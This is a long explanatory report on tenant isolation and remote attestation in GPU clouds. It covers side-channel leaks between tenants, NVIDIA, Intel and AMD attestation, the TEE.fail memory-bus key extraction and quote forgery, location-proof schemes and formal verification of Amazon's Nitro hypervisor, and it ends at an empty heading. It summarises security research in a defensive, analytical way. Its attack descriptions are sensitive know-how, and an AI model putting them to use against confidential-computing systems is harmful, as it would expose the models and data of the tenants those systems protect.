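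The August article does not say which of the failing providers were certified, so its results can't be used to measure how well a certificate predicts security. Suppose that 20 of the 25 providers were certified and eight of those 20 failed badly, a rate of 40%. Certified providers would have done better than uncertified ones if all five uncertified providers also failed badly, but worse if only one did.

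The provider with four outdated components probably had a certificate, because it had a Bronze rating and lacking a certificate could have kept it out of that tier. But this is a guess about a single provider, which the team presumably chose as a striking example.

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* describes cases but gives no failure rates, so readers can't check the "most" in its title. The 25 providers were not a random sample. They had agreed to give a cluster to a firm that would rate them publicly, and the worst providers may not have taken part. On the other hand, at least one cluster was set up in a hurry for the test, and paying customers may get a better one.

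### The replies, and who stands to gain

SemiAnalysis sells data and consulting on the GPU cloud market, and part of the August article is for paying subscribers, so it benefits from alarming findings. But it also reported no clear change in published flaws in five widely used pieces of software, including NVIDIA's GPU driver and Kubernetes, after expecting AI tools to cause a surge. The providers' fixes support many of the individual findings.

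Nanos and colleagues are the main source for the providers' side. After a test in 2025, they published a sentence about machines visible on one provider's network. The provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or reword it, arguing that it could hurt the brand and that engineers had fixed the problem by the end of that year. Nanos and colleagues kept the finding but corrected the month of the test.

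vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) accepts the account of the worst case and blames the provider's setup. The product has a mode with shared servers, intended for teams within one company, and another with private servers for each tenant. The provider had used the shared mode against the documentation's advice. "No boundary survives misconfiguration," the company writes, adding that virtual machines and networks fail too.

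vCluster is not a neutral witness. It sells the remedy it recommends, and SemiAnalysis names its product in the rating's security criteria, as vCluster (2026) advertises. However, it worked with the provider on the repair before the article appeared, so it had some direct knowledge of the case. It also volunteers that CoreWeave once used the shared mode for its customers, before building its own Kubernetes service.

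*Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a large customer. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote that he had spoken to "top" neoclouds that "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". He found only one whose safeguards he would trust with customers' work, apparently Nebius, which Databricks already uses. His remarks are secondhand and give no technical detail, but he had a practical reason to check providers' safeguards.

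### Leaks between correctly configured tenants

Every problem SemiAnalysis found has a known fix. Two academic papers from 2026 describe leaks that can remain even when the software is current and the settings are correct. In both, the attacker uses a side channel. It measures small delays in its own work, caused by hardware or software it shares with the victim, and infers what the victim is doing without reading the victim's memory.

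*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can split the GPU into partitions for different tenants. The GPU counts its reads from each region of the CPU's memory, and after 256 reads it arranges for the data to move closer. All the partitions share only 256 of these counters, and the tenants in the study also shared the driver that moves the data. A busy tenant can therefore delay or prevent moves of an attacker's data, and the attacker can notice.

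The attacker could tell from the delays which of 20 language models its neighbor was running, with up to 94% accuracy. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained the attack on one machine and tried it on another, rented from Lambda, accuracy fell to 72%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. They could also estimate the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. They tested this with only 20 prompts, one small model and one request at a time. Two cooperating tenants could use the shared counters to pass messages between partitions at about 8,500 bits per second, fast enough to leak an encryption key almost instantly.

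NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers reply that the attack does not require tenants to physically share NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak is limited, since the attack does not recover prompt text or weights. But knowing which model a competitor runs can be valuable, and a tenant who has read that MIG isolates partitions in hardware would not expect a neighbor to learn this. The researchers suggest giving each partition its own counters and separating the partitions' use of the driver.

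Some information can still leak between tenants when each has a whole GPU. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrated a leak between separate GPUs in the same server. Both GPUs use the server's main memory through the same controller. When the victim's GPU writes to many different parts of that memory, the attacker's reads take slightly longer. The attacker can time these reads to tell when a language model starts and finishes an answer, and so roughly how long the answer is.

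Under good conditions, the correlation between estimated and actual answer lengths was 0.99. The attacker could sometimes also tell that a model had refused a request, because refusals are often short. This did not work on Mistral-7B, which usually answered the forbidden questions at full length. Estimating answer length succeeded on only six of nine fresh runs of the three larger models. The attack needed gaps of about two seconds between requests and a model that was constantly writing to main memory. Against vLLM with LMCache, a common setup for serving models commercially, it did no better than chance.

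The leak disappeared when Song and colleagues switched off the hardware that translates memory addresses for the GPUs, but this is a poor remedy because the same hardware restricts which parts of main memory each GPU can reach. Placing tenants on different memory controllers is a better remedy. On a server with two controllers, a victim slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they did not.

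Both papers refute the claim that a neighbor can learn nothing about a tenant's work, which a customer might easily take "isolated" to mean. They don't refute the narrower claim that no other tenant can read or change this tenant's GPU memory. Both attacks require the spy and the victim to be on the same server, so neither works against a tenant who rents the whole machine.

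## Remote attestation on NVIDIA GPUs

A tenant who rents a whole server doesn't share it with other tenants, but the provider still controls the firmware, the host's software and the building. In remote attestation, the hardware signs measurements of its own firmware, so the tenant can check some of what the provider controls without relying on the provider's word.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation (including the H100) and extended it in the Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300). Much of the system is closed, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs the H100's procedure from NVIDIA's patents and intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU.

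### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, calls the three parties the attester, the verifier and the relying party. Suppose an AI company wants to run a secret model at a GPU cloud. The rented server is the attester. The verifier is a program that checks the server's evidence. The relying party is the company's key server, which sends the rented server the key for decrypting the model's weights only if the check succeeds.

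The purpose of attestation is to inform the relying party's decision. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for trusted hardware, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier has no effect on security if it merely logs results where nobody looks.

NVIDIA certifies its own GPUs and supplies the reference values for their firmware. It also runs an online verifier, so a customer who uses it depends on NVIDIA for everything except the final decision. The cloud provider does none of this, so the evidence is more independent of the provider than a SOC 2 report is.

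### From a fused secret to a ready GPU

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each GPU. Only one security processor inside the GPU can read this device identity key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the key to show that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

When the GPU starts, it first runs a small program that nobody can change. This program loads the first piece of replaceable firmware and checks NVIDIA's signature on it. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the public attestation key, which links that key to the chip.

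A verifier running in the tenant's virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the lowest two, first the attestation key's certificate and then the one for the individual GPU. The driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. Because a tampered driver could supply a false root, the verifier discards that certificate and uses its own copy of the root. It checks each signature in the chain and queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

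Next, the verifier asks for the report and sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of challenge as the start of traditional remote attestation. The GPU signs the nonce along with its measurements. Without the nonce, a provider could replay a report it had recorded last month, before it loaded bad firmware.

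The H100's report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's startup firmware. The verifier checks the report's signature, downloads NVIDIA's signed files of reference values for those versions and compares each hash with its reference value. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

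If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, in which it accepts work. Sources differ somewhat on how strict this last step is. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain validates. In the reconstruction of the H100, the driver and the GPU agree on their shared secret earlier, during startup, and the user's side decides whether to make the GPU ready. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different GPU generations. But a ready H100 probably doesn't prove that anyone checked its report.

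### Why the processor has to report too

The GPU's report does not cover the virtual machine that sends work to the GPU. That virtual machine holds the weights and prompts before they reach the GPU, and it fully controls the GPU's configuration. A provider could attach a secure GPU to an ordinary virtual machine and read everything in it.

The customer therefore also needs evidence from the server's main processor. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP both run confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never has. Both can also sign a statement about what the virtual machine contained when it started.

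With TDX, the provider's untrusted hypervisor requests a new virtual machine, and a trusted Intel module measures its contents while creating it. When the virtual machine requests a report, the processor adds a code to the measurements showing that they came from that processor. A separate protected program checks this code and signs a "quote", which anyone with Intel's certificates can verify. The hypervisor carries the data between the processor and this program but can't alter it undetected.

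The processor and GPU reports must also come from the same server. Otherwise, a dishonest provider might combine a genuine processor report with a genuine GPU report from another server. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, the measured virtual machine prevents this by obtaining the GPU's report and including it in the data that the processor's quote covers. NVIDIA's online service checks the evidence from both chips as one bundle, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Vertebrae, a customer quoted by Google Cloud, has a product that processes sensitive work discussions and needs hardware-signed evidence for both the CPU and the GPU.

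### What a valid report leaves open

If both reports pass verification, the customer has good evidence that the chips are genuine, that they loaded firmware and software the customer recognizes, and that the protected mode is on. This assumes that nobody has obtained the signing keys, as researchers did in the TEE.fail attack of 2025. Attestation supports the claim that no employee of the provider can read a tenant's GPU memory far more directly than a SOC 2 report does, because it concerns this particular server and the customer can repeat the check.

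However, code can have the right hash and still have flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found several weaknesses in an H100 that was working as NVIDIA designed it. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange commands through memory that the host can read. The driver encrypts the commands but leaves most of the accompanying metadata unencrypted, so a hostile host can follow the traffic and could reorder, repeat or drop commands. When the researchers scanned the GPU's control registers from the host with protected mode on, almost all returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public documentation explains what most of them do. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. An H100 with these weaknesses would still pass attestation because its firmware is what NVIDIA approved.

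A matching hash also means little if nobody independent has examined the software. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a government forcing a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build. The machine would correctly report that build's hash, and a customer who got the reference value from the provider would see a match. The group proposes either an audit that all customers can rely on or publishing the software, with a transparency log to stop anyone from quietly replacing it later. Apple keeps such a log for its Private Cloud Compute. Most of the relevant firmware for NVIDIA's GPUs remains closed.

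A report also doesn't give the machine's location. The certificates identify the chip, which has no information about what building it is in. The Trusted Computing Group says a cloud operator can check whether a device is in the expected data center, because the operator controls the supply chain and the installation. A customer that needs its data to stay in Germany, or that worries about someone with physical access, still has to trust what the provider says.

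### Continuous attestation

The remaining gap is the period after startup. The Trusted Computing Group writes that customers now expect "continuous, remote proof" that machines are genuine and behaving correctly, but NVIDIA calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event". A provider that advertises continuous attestation may just be repeating the startup check on a schedule, and the usefulness of that depends on what the repeated check can detect.

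Suppose a customer checks its server every day at 9:00. On Monday at 9:00 the confidential virtual machine starts and passes the check. At 14:00 an intruder takes control of the inference software by sending a malformed request that exploits a flaw in it. The intruder is now inside the protected area and can read the prompts and weights there.

On Tuesday at 9:00 the verifier sends a new nonce, and both chips sign new reports. The nonce shows that the signatures are fresh, but the hashes describe what the machine loaded on Monday morning. The intruder has changed only the memory of a running program, so the hashes still match the expected values. The daily checks would keep passing for 30 days with the intruder still present, and checking every minute would not detect the intruder either.

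Software in the virtual machine can add measurements while it runs, for instance of every program it starts. This helps against an intruder who has to start a new program, but not much against one who already controls the software that takes the measurements, because that intruder can leave the new program out.

A daily check can catch a different kind of change, such as a restart with an old, vulnerable version of the firmware. If someone does this at 14:00 on Monday, Tuesday's 09:00 check reveals it 19 hours later. For a restart at a random time, the average delay is 12 hours. If the approved firmware is restored after six hours, a daily check has only a one-in-four chance of falling within that window. A better rule is to require a successful check after every start, before the server receives any weights or prompts. A server running the old firmware then never receives them, so the interval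 between routine checks hardly matters.

The best reason to repeat attestation is probably that the information used to verify a server can change. NVIDIA may revoke a certificate, or the customer may stop accepting a firmware version after someone finds a flaw in it. A server that passed when it started last month would then fail the next check.

More frequent checks produce more false alarms, because attestation itself can malfunction. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single wrong result could cause hardware worth millions of dollars to be condemned. If one check in 100,000 wrongly failed, a provider that checked 10,000 GPUs daily would have a false alarm about every ten days. With hourly checks it would have more than two a day, and its staff might learn to ignore them.

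### Research on running software and on models

Catching the intruder in the example would require measuring what the software does after it loads. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPU attestation has so far been limited to checks at load time. It cites earlier work in which an oversized input overwrote a GPU program's record of where to continue, allowing the attacker to redirect the program. The program's file never changed, so a load-time check would have passed.

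WarpGuard uses control-flow attestation. Before the program runs, a verifier maps the paths that execution may legitimately take through the code. The system then records the path taken and compares it with the map. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, that normally execute the same instruction together, so one entry per warp is usually enough. This avoids the enormous record that would result from logging each of the thousands of threads a GPU runs at once.

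WarpGuard also checks the handover from CPU to GPU, using a list of which GPU programs each point in the CPU's code may start and with what settings. In Lindenmeier and colleagues' example, a robot has several legitimate vision models, and an attacker makes it use one that rarely reports obstacles. This check detects the switch even though each program is unaltered and follows a permitted path.

The team, most of whom work at NVIDIA, reproduced the earlier GPU attack and detected it with WarpGuard. They describe the slowdown as moderate. They tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices, and assumed that its operating system and drivers could be trusted. WarpGuard also doesn't cover attackers who inject their own code, which is easier on NVIDIA GPUs because they can execute code from writable memory. It would need more work before a GPU cloud could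 offer it for a server running a large language model.

Firmware hashes also don't show what was done with a model. PAL\*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, addresses this through property attestation, which provides evidence of how inputs, an operation and outputs are related. For example, a company could show that it produced a certain model by fine-tuning another on a certain dataset, without revealing the models or the data.

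Training datasets can be too large for protected memory, so they stay on an untrusted disk, and the training program reads records from them in random order. An ordinary hash of the dataset depends on the order of the records, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the results in a way that does not depend on order, just as adding numbers in any order gives the same sum. If someone alters a record on the disk, the combined value changes.

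On a server with Intel TDX and an H100, PAL\*M added less than 11% to the time common operations take. The team modeled the protocol in Tamarin, a program for analyzing security protocols, and confirmed that its guarantees hold under assumptions that exclude side channels and physical attacks. PAL\*M would be useful to a regulator, or to a customer who suspects that a provider is serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. It would not reveal an intruder who had taken over the measuring software.

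### Several GPUs on Hopper and Blackwell

Large models need several GPUs, so the connections between the GPUs have to be protected too. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) compares how the two generations do this. On Hopper, Protected PCIe mode gives one tenant the whole group of connected GPUs. Because no other tenant uses those connections, the tenant treats them as private. A tenant who needs only two GPUs still has to take the whole group, which wastes the rest.

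Blackwell servers can encrypt traffic on NVLink, which connects the GPUs. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the provider could split eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and give each group to a different tenant, while the tenants shared the switches between the GPUs. Two confidential tenants with two GPUs each ran at the same time, and each saw only its own pair. Within one tenant, data moved between GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. A bug on the host prevented Yin and Wang from running computations across all eight GPUs.

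Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, also identified a gap in the evidence. Fabric Manager, a program that runs on the provider's side, sets up the switches before the tenant's virtual machine starts. The tenant can verify the processor's evidence, each GPU's report and the ready state, and can see whether the connection looks healthy. It cannot yet verify which version of Fabric Manager ran, how the provider configured it, or the routing tables that determine where NVLink traffic can go, because the signed evidence does not include them.

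Yin and Wang did not demonstrate an attack through this gap, and the encryption on NVLink should make misdirected traffic hard to read. Still, SemiAnalysis found providers that had misconfigured their InfiniBand network partitions, and a tenant on a divided B300 has no signed evidence to rule out a similar mistake inside the server. A tenant with a single GPU and no NVLink doesn't have this problem. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can itself be attested. Until that happens, they argue, providers should tell customers about the dependency.

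### The cost in speed

Protection that halves the speed of a server would stay switched off. The published measurements vary widely, mostly because of differences in software:

| Hardware | Work | Loss of throughput | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B200, one GPU | Inference, tuned software | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, eight GPUs | Inference, tuned software | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
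| B200, one GPU | Inference, standard software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, eight GPUs | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Inference, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| B300 | Inference, default settings | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |

Confidential computing has almost no effect on the speed of the GPU's own arithmetic. In Yin and Wang's test, a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown occurs when data or commands pass between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, because each transfer is encrypted and passes through a shared buffer. Yin and Wang found that the transfer rate to the GPU fell from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting each piece of work to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer.

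Software that makes many small transfers therefore slows down the most, but this can often be fixed. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, each step of generating text took 2.4 times as long with protection on, but only 1.04 times as long after they bundled all the step's commands into one submission. In one case, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed by turning off a scheduling feature that normally saves time. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 with a loader designed for confidential mode.

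The slowdown is harder to fix when training on several GPUs, because they exchange so much encrypted data over NVLink. Neither study measured traffic between servers, so neither gives a figure for the largest training runs, which use thousands of GPUs.

All three sources have a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and both their company and Phala benefit if customers consider the slowdown manageable, though each also published the poor results for standard software. Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. NVIDIA's headline figure for confidential computing is 98% of normal performance, but in its own table, throughput reached that level in only two of 14 settings, and the average loss was just under 4%.

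Asad and Grunseid's figures leave out attestation and startup time. NVIDIA says that a check at startup adds no delay to individual requests, which is reasonable as long as the check happens only at startup.

### Google's confidential TPU

Google makes its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). On November 9, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced a version for confidential computing, the TPU 8tx. It is for regulated companies and governments that want to run valuable models on sensitive data, according to *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026). AMD supplies the main processors and calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*).

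TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. Direct access might avoid some of the copying that slows NVIDIA's GPUs, and Google promises a "near-zero" performance penalty. But TechRadar also reported that key security details were unpublished. In the statements Gibson relays, AMD and Google do not explain what signed report a customer would get, which firmware it would cover, or where the reference values would come from. Google still stated in its documentation that customers could not attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines.

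Those details matter more for a TPU than for an NVIDIA GPU. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a chipmaker and a cloud operator are less likely to collude against a customer when they are separate companies. Google both designs the TPUs and runs the servers in its cloud, so the only separate chipmaker is AMD, which can vouch for the host processor. TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centers. There, a model's owner could use Google's signature to check on an operator other than Google.

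## The TEE.fail attack and evidence of where a machine stands

Remote attestation works only while the chips' signing keys stay secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that took such a key from an Intel server. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for the protected area used in confidential computing. *Poster*, a summary by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, describes a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the data passing between them. The team built it for under $1,000 with secondhand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and some companies had dismissed physical attacks as needing an expensive laboratory.

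The attacker also needs control of the host's software to steer what the protected program does during the recording. An outside intruder would rarely have both kinds of access, but a GPU cloud has both on every server it owns and keeps in its own data centers.

The server had all of Intel's security updates, and Intel's checks rated it "UpToDate", the best status. The researchers recovered the key that certifies the keys used to sign Intel's quotes. Anyone who holds the recovered key can sign a quote with any contents, on any computer. One forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

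### Why repeated ciphertext leaks information

The device records only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the confidential virtual machine's data. But the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under a given key (Intel, 2025).

Suppose a hospital's program writes each patient's test result, "positive" or "negative", to the same address. An observer sees the same two scrambled strings recur. Once they learn one patient's result, they know everyone's, without breaking the encryption. Cryptographic software can have the same problem if it uses a limited set of values in an order that depends on its secret key, because the pattern of repeats can reveal the key.

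Intel's older protection for PCs did not have this weakness, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory, too little for most language models. The server version covers up to a terabyte. Intel's paper rates the server version's protection of confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial" and says it works best when the attacker sees the ciphertext only once, for example after restarting a machine to read what remains in its memory. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption hardware, so existing processors will remain vulnerable.

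AMD's newest servers hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, which blocks earlier software-only attacks. This doesn't stop a device attached to the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues used one to recover signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

Two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory and targeted SGX, an Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Intel (2025) explains that WireTap passively recorded ciphertext, much as TEE.fail does, whereas Battering RAM redirected memory addresses and so could read and change protected data. Intel says that an optional integrity check on its newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. After WireTap, Phala decided to shut down its SGX servers and rely on TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing,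 but TEE.fail, disclosed four weeks after WireTap, also broke TDX.

### Passing off another computer's GPU report

Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to forge the processor's quote, which normally ties a GPU's report to a protected virtual machine. They then presented a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from the GPU. A nonce doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the GPU in the other computer can sign a fresh one on request.

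TEE.fail demonstrates this attack on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in Intel's confidential virtual machines. A tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any hardware protection. A customer who released model weights after such a check would have sent them to an ordinary server, where the operator could copy them.

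The team also attacked BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and uses TDX to keep those transactions private. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the team had attacked a non-production copy in a lab. Flashbots requires real operators to use approved clouds, and it checks their network addresses as well as their attestations. The experiment therefore shows that an operator with physical access to a server could carry out the attack, but not that anyone had done so against BuilderNet's users.

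On Secret, a network that runs smart contracts on private data, all the validating machines share one master key. The TEE.fail attack extracted a private key from a node's protected memory, and that key could be used to obtain the master key without forging a quote. A single dishonest operator could therefore compromise the privacy of the whole network.

### The vendors' reply

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both state that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no fix. Intel had already described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, so its position predates the attack. Intel also tells customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected.

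The reply is strongest for a well-guarded data center. The Ritual engineer says Google's has armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a working server and retrieve the results, and several people would probably know about it. The attack itself takes only about 15 minutes, so much of the difficulty is in getting to the server.

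The reply is much weaker for a network that admits anyone with a valid quote, because the attacker can be the machine's owner, working at home without any physical security to bypass. Such networks often use confidential computing so that users do not have to trust the operators. If users must trust the operators anyway, most of the reason for using it is gone.

GPU clouds fall between these cases, because some own their data centers while others rent space or list other hosts' machines. Even where guards keep strangers out, they let in the provider's own technicians. A claim that no employee of the provider can read a tenant's GPU memory therefore covers some people whom the threat model excludes.

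Guarding the tenant's server also doesn't help if the quote came from another machine. A dishonest provider could buy a secondhand Intel server, extract its key in a workshop, and use that key to forge quotes for ordinary machines in a well-guarded data center. The tenant needs to know that the quote came from a particular machine and that nobody has tampered with that machine.

Attackers do not always need physical access, so locks and guards are not a complete defense. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's older Milan processors that recovered the secret seed behind the chip's attestation key.

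### Approved machines and the Proof of Cloud registry

The simplest response is a list of approved machines. The customer accepts quotes only from processors it believes are in secure places, and releases no secrets to any others. A key stolen from an unlisted machine is then useless, because its certificate identifies a processor that is not on the list. The customer has to trust whoever compiled the list. A company that rents the same 50 servers for a year could have its own staff compile it by visiting the servers and recording their identities. Otherwise the provider probably compiles it.

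A group of companies, including Phala and Secret Labs, set up the Proof of Cloud alliance to share this work. Secret Labs describes it as operators checking that one another's servers are in data centers that prevent physical access. According to zkVerify (2025), another member, the alliance keeps a public registry that links hardware identities to facilities, and several members must check and sign each entry. The customer trusts the members collectively, which is better than trusting one company, but members that sell confidential computing have a shared interest in people believing it is safe.

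The alliance's first ceremony covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. According to zkVerify, it included random challenges and live checks of Intel quotes. The challenges and checks can show that a machine with a certain key responded, but not which building it was in, so evidence of its location has to come from the members' audits and visits.

Phala advertises that Proof of Cloud lets anyone confirm the location of every node and detect relocated hardware immediately. According to the Ritual engineer, however, human witnesses check machines one at a time, and the planned continuous monitoring does not yet exist. The registry also had no public interface for looking up entries. Checking by hand is practical for five machines, but a cloud with 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would need 1,250 checks, and more whenever it replaced a processor.

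### Data Center Execution Assurance

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic method called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which is separate from the alliance's registry despite the paper's title. DCEA adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that holds a server's boot measurements. The cloud provider issues the TPM's certificate, so a valid signature from the TPM points to a machine in that provider's fleet.

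The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its report. The verifier then sends a nonce to the virtual machine and the TPM, and compares the measurements that both should have recorded. If an operator ran the virtual machine in a basement and forwarded requests for the TPM to a real cloud server, the virtual machine's report would contain the hash of the wrong key, or the measurements would disagree. On bare-metal servers, the TPM signs only if the host started with approved software, so the customer also gets evidence about the hypervisor.

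The DCEA team built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors and proved mathematically that the protocol ties a workload to its location, assuming, among other things, that the signing keys in the processor and the TPM are sound. DCEA therefore might not stop someone who already had a stolen Intel key and could put any hash into a forged quote. It mainly helps keep workloads in buildings where stealing a key is difficult.

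With DCEA, the customer trusts the chipmaker and also the cloud provider's word about its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would not attack its own servers because the damage to its reputation would far outweigh any gain. This argument is convincing for Google, which has an enormous cloud business, but less so for a small neocloud that holds model weights worth more than the whole company. It also barely applies to an employee acting alone.

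### Intel's platform ownership endorsements

Intel has proposed a simpler scheme. When a provider installs a server, the machine generates an identity number that later appears in its quotes. The provider signs an endorsement, a statement that the machine with this number belongs to a named owner. The verifier accepts the owner's name only if the number in the quote matches the one in the endorsement. A quote signed with a key stolen from a machine outside the provider's fleet should fail this check because it would have the wrong number.

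The customer is trusting whoever signed the endorsement, which is usually the provider or someone acting for it, not Intel. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft standard by Intel engineers, warn that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. An endorsement also identifies a server's owner but not the building it is in. If a provider endorsed servers in both Germany and Texas, a customer could not tell from the owner's name alone which country its data was in.

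An endorsement can also remain valid after a server has moved. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that someone at a data center could remove an endorsed server, and it would continue to produce valid evidence from its new location. Intel's tool gives endorsements a lifetime of five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods. If a thief took a server one year after its endorsement, customers might keep accepting the endorsement for four more. The draft has no built-in way to cancel a single endorsement. The provider could revoke the certificate that signed it, but this would also cancel every other endorsement signed with that certificate. Resetting a server before selling it gives it a new number, which solves the problem for honest sales but not for theft.

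Benny_Intel wrote in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice on Intel's forum, that the first version of the company's tool only extracted machine identities. The Ritual engineer found that Azure already signs evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in its cloud, but that Google Cloud did not do so for its ordinary ones. Google was reportedly working on this. It publishes the firmware these machines load, so someone could run it at home on an Intel server and get an attestation that looks the same. AMD had not announced an equivalent to Intel's endorsements.

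### Inspecting the building

Each of these methods relies on a person or company to establish that a server is in a safe place. A signed statement identifies who made the claim, and a customer can hold them to it, but only an inspection can show whether the building is secure. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits can cover physical controls such as locks and visitor logs, so a customer who uses attestation to avoid relying on auditors still relies on them for physical security.

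Inspecting the inside of the server once a year would not be enough to detect this attack reliably, because the attacker needs the recording device only until they have the key. They can then remove it and continue forging quotes.

It would be more useful to have year-round records of who entered the room, who opened which server, and which machines left for repair. An inspector could also compare the approved hardware identities with the machines in the racks. A SOC 2 Type II report might cover some of this, though probably from a sample. If the provider rents its building and its SOC 2 report excludes the landlord's controls, the customer would also need the landlord's report.

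## The formal proof of isolation in Amazon's Nitro hypervisor

Even if a customer knows which hypervisor a server runs and which building it is in, the hypervisor may have a flaw that lets one tenant read another's memory. Testing can find such flaws but can't show that none remain. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program, or a precise model of it, behaves as intended for every possible state and input. In June 2026 Amazon released a version of its Nitro hypervisor with a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, much of which it had formally verified.

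Suppose a program has to check that a tenant's memory request stays inside the tenant's own area, which ends at address 5,000. It adds the starting address to the requested length and approves the request if the sum is at most 5,000. But a 64-bit number can only reach about 18 quintillion before it starts again from zero. A tenant who requests an extremely large amount of memory can make the sum wrap around to 3,000, and the program approves the request.

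A good tester would try some very large numbers and might well find this flaw. Nobody could test every case, because the two inputs have about 3.4 × 10^38 combinations, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion tests per second. To prove the program correct, someone has to show that the sum never gets too large. If nothing earlier in the program limits the length, they can't prove this and discover the flaw at that line.

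Proofs about real software are far too long for people to check by eye, so Amazon used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* describes the one it chose, which is free and open source. People still do much of the work of finding the proof, with some automated help, but only a limited part of the assistant's code can accept a statement as a theorem, so a faulty step is very unlikely to get through. The team could still prove the wrong thing. If its definition of "private data" had left out the processor's registers, Isabelle would have accepted a valid proof that memory was safe even if the registers leaked.

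### A small component that controls memory

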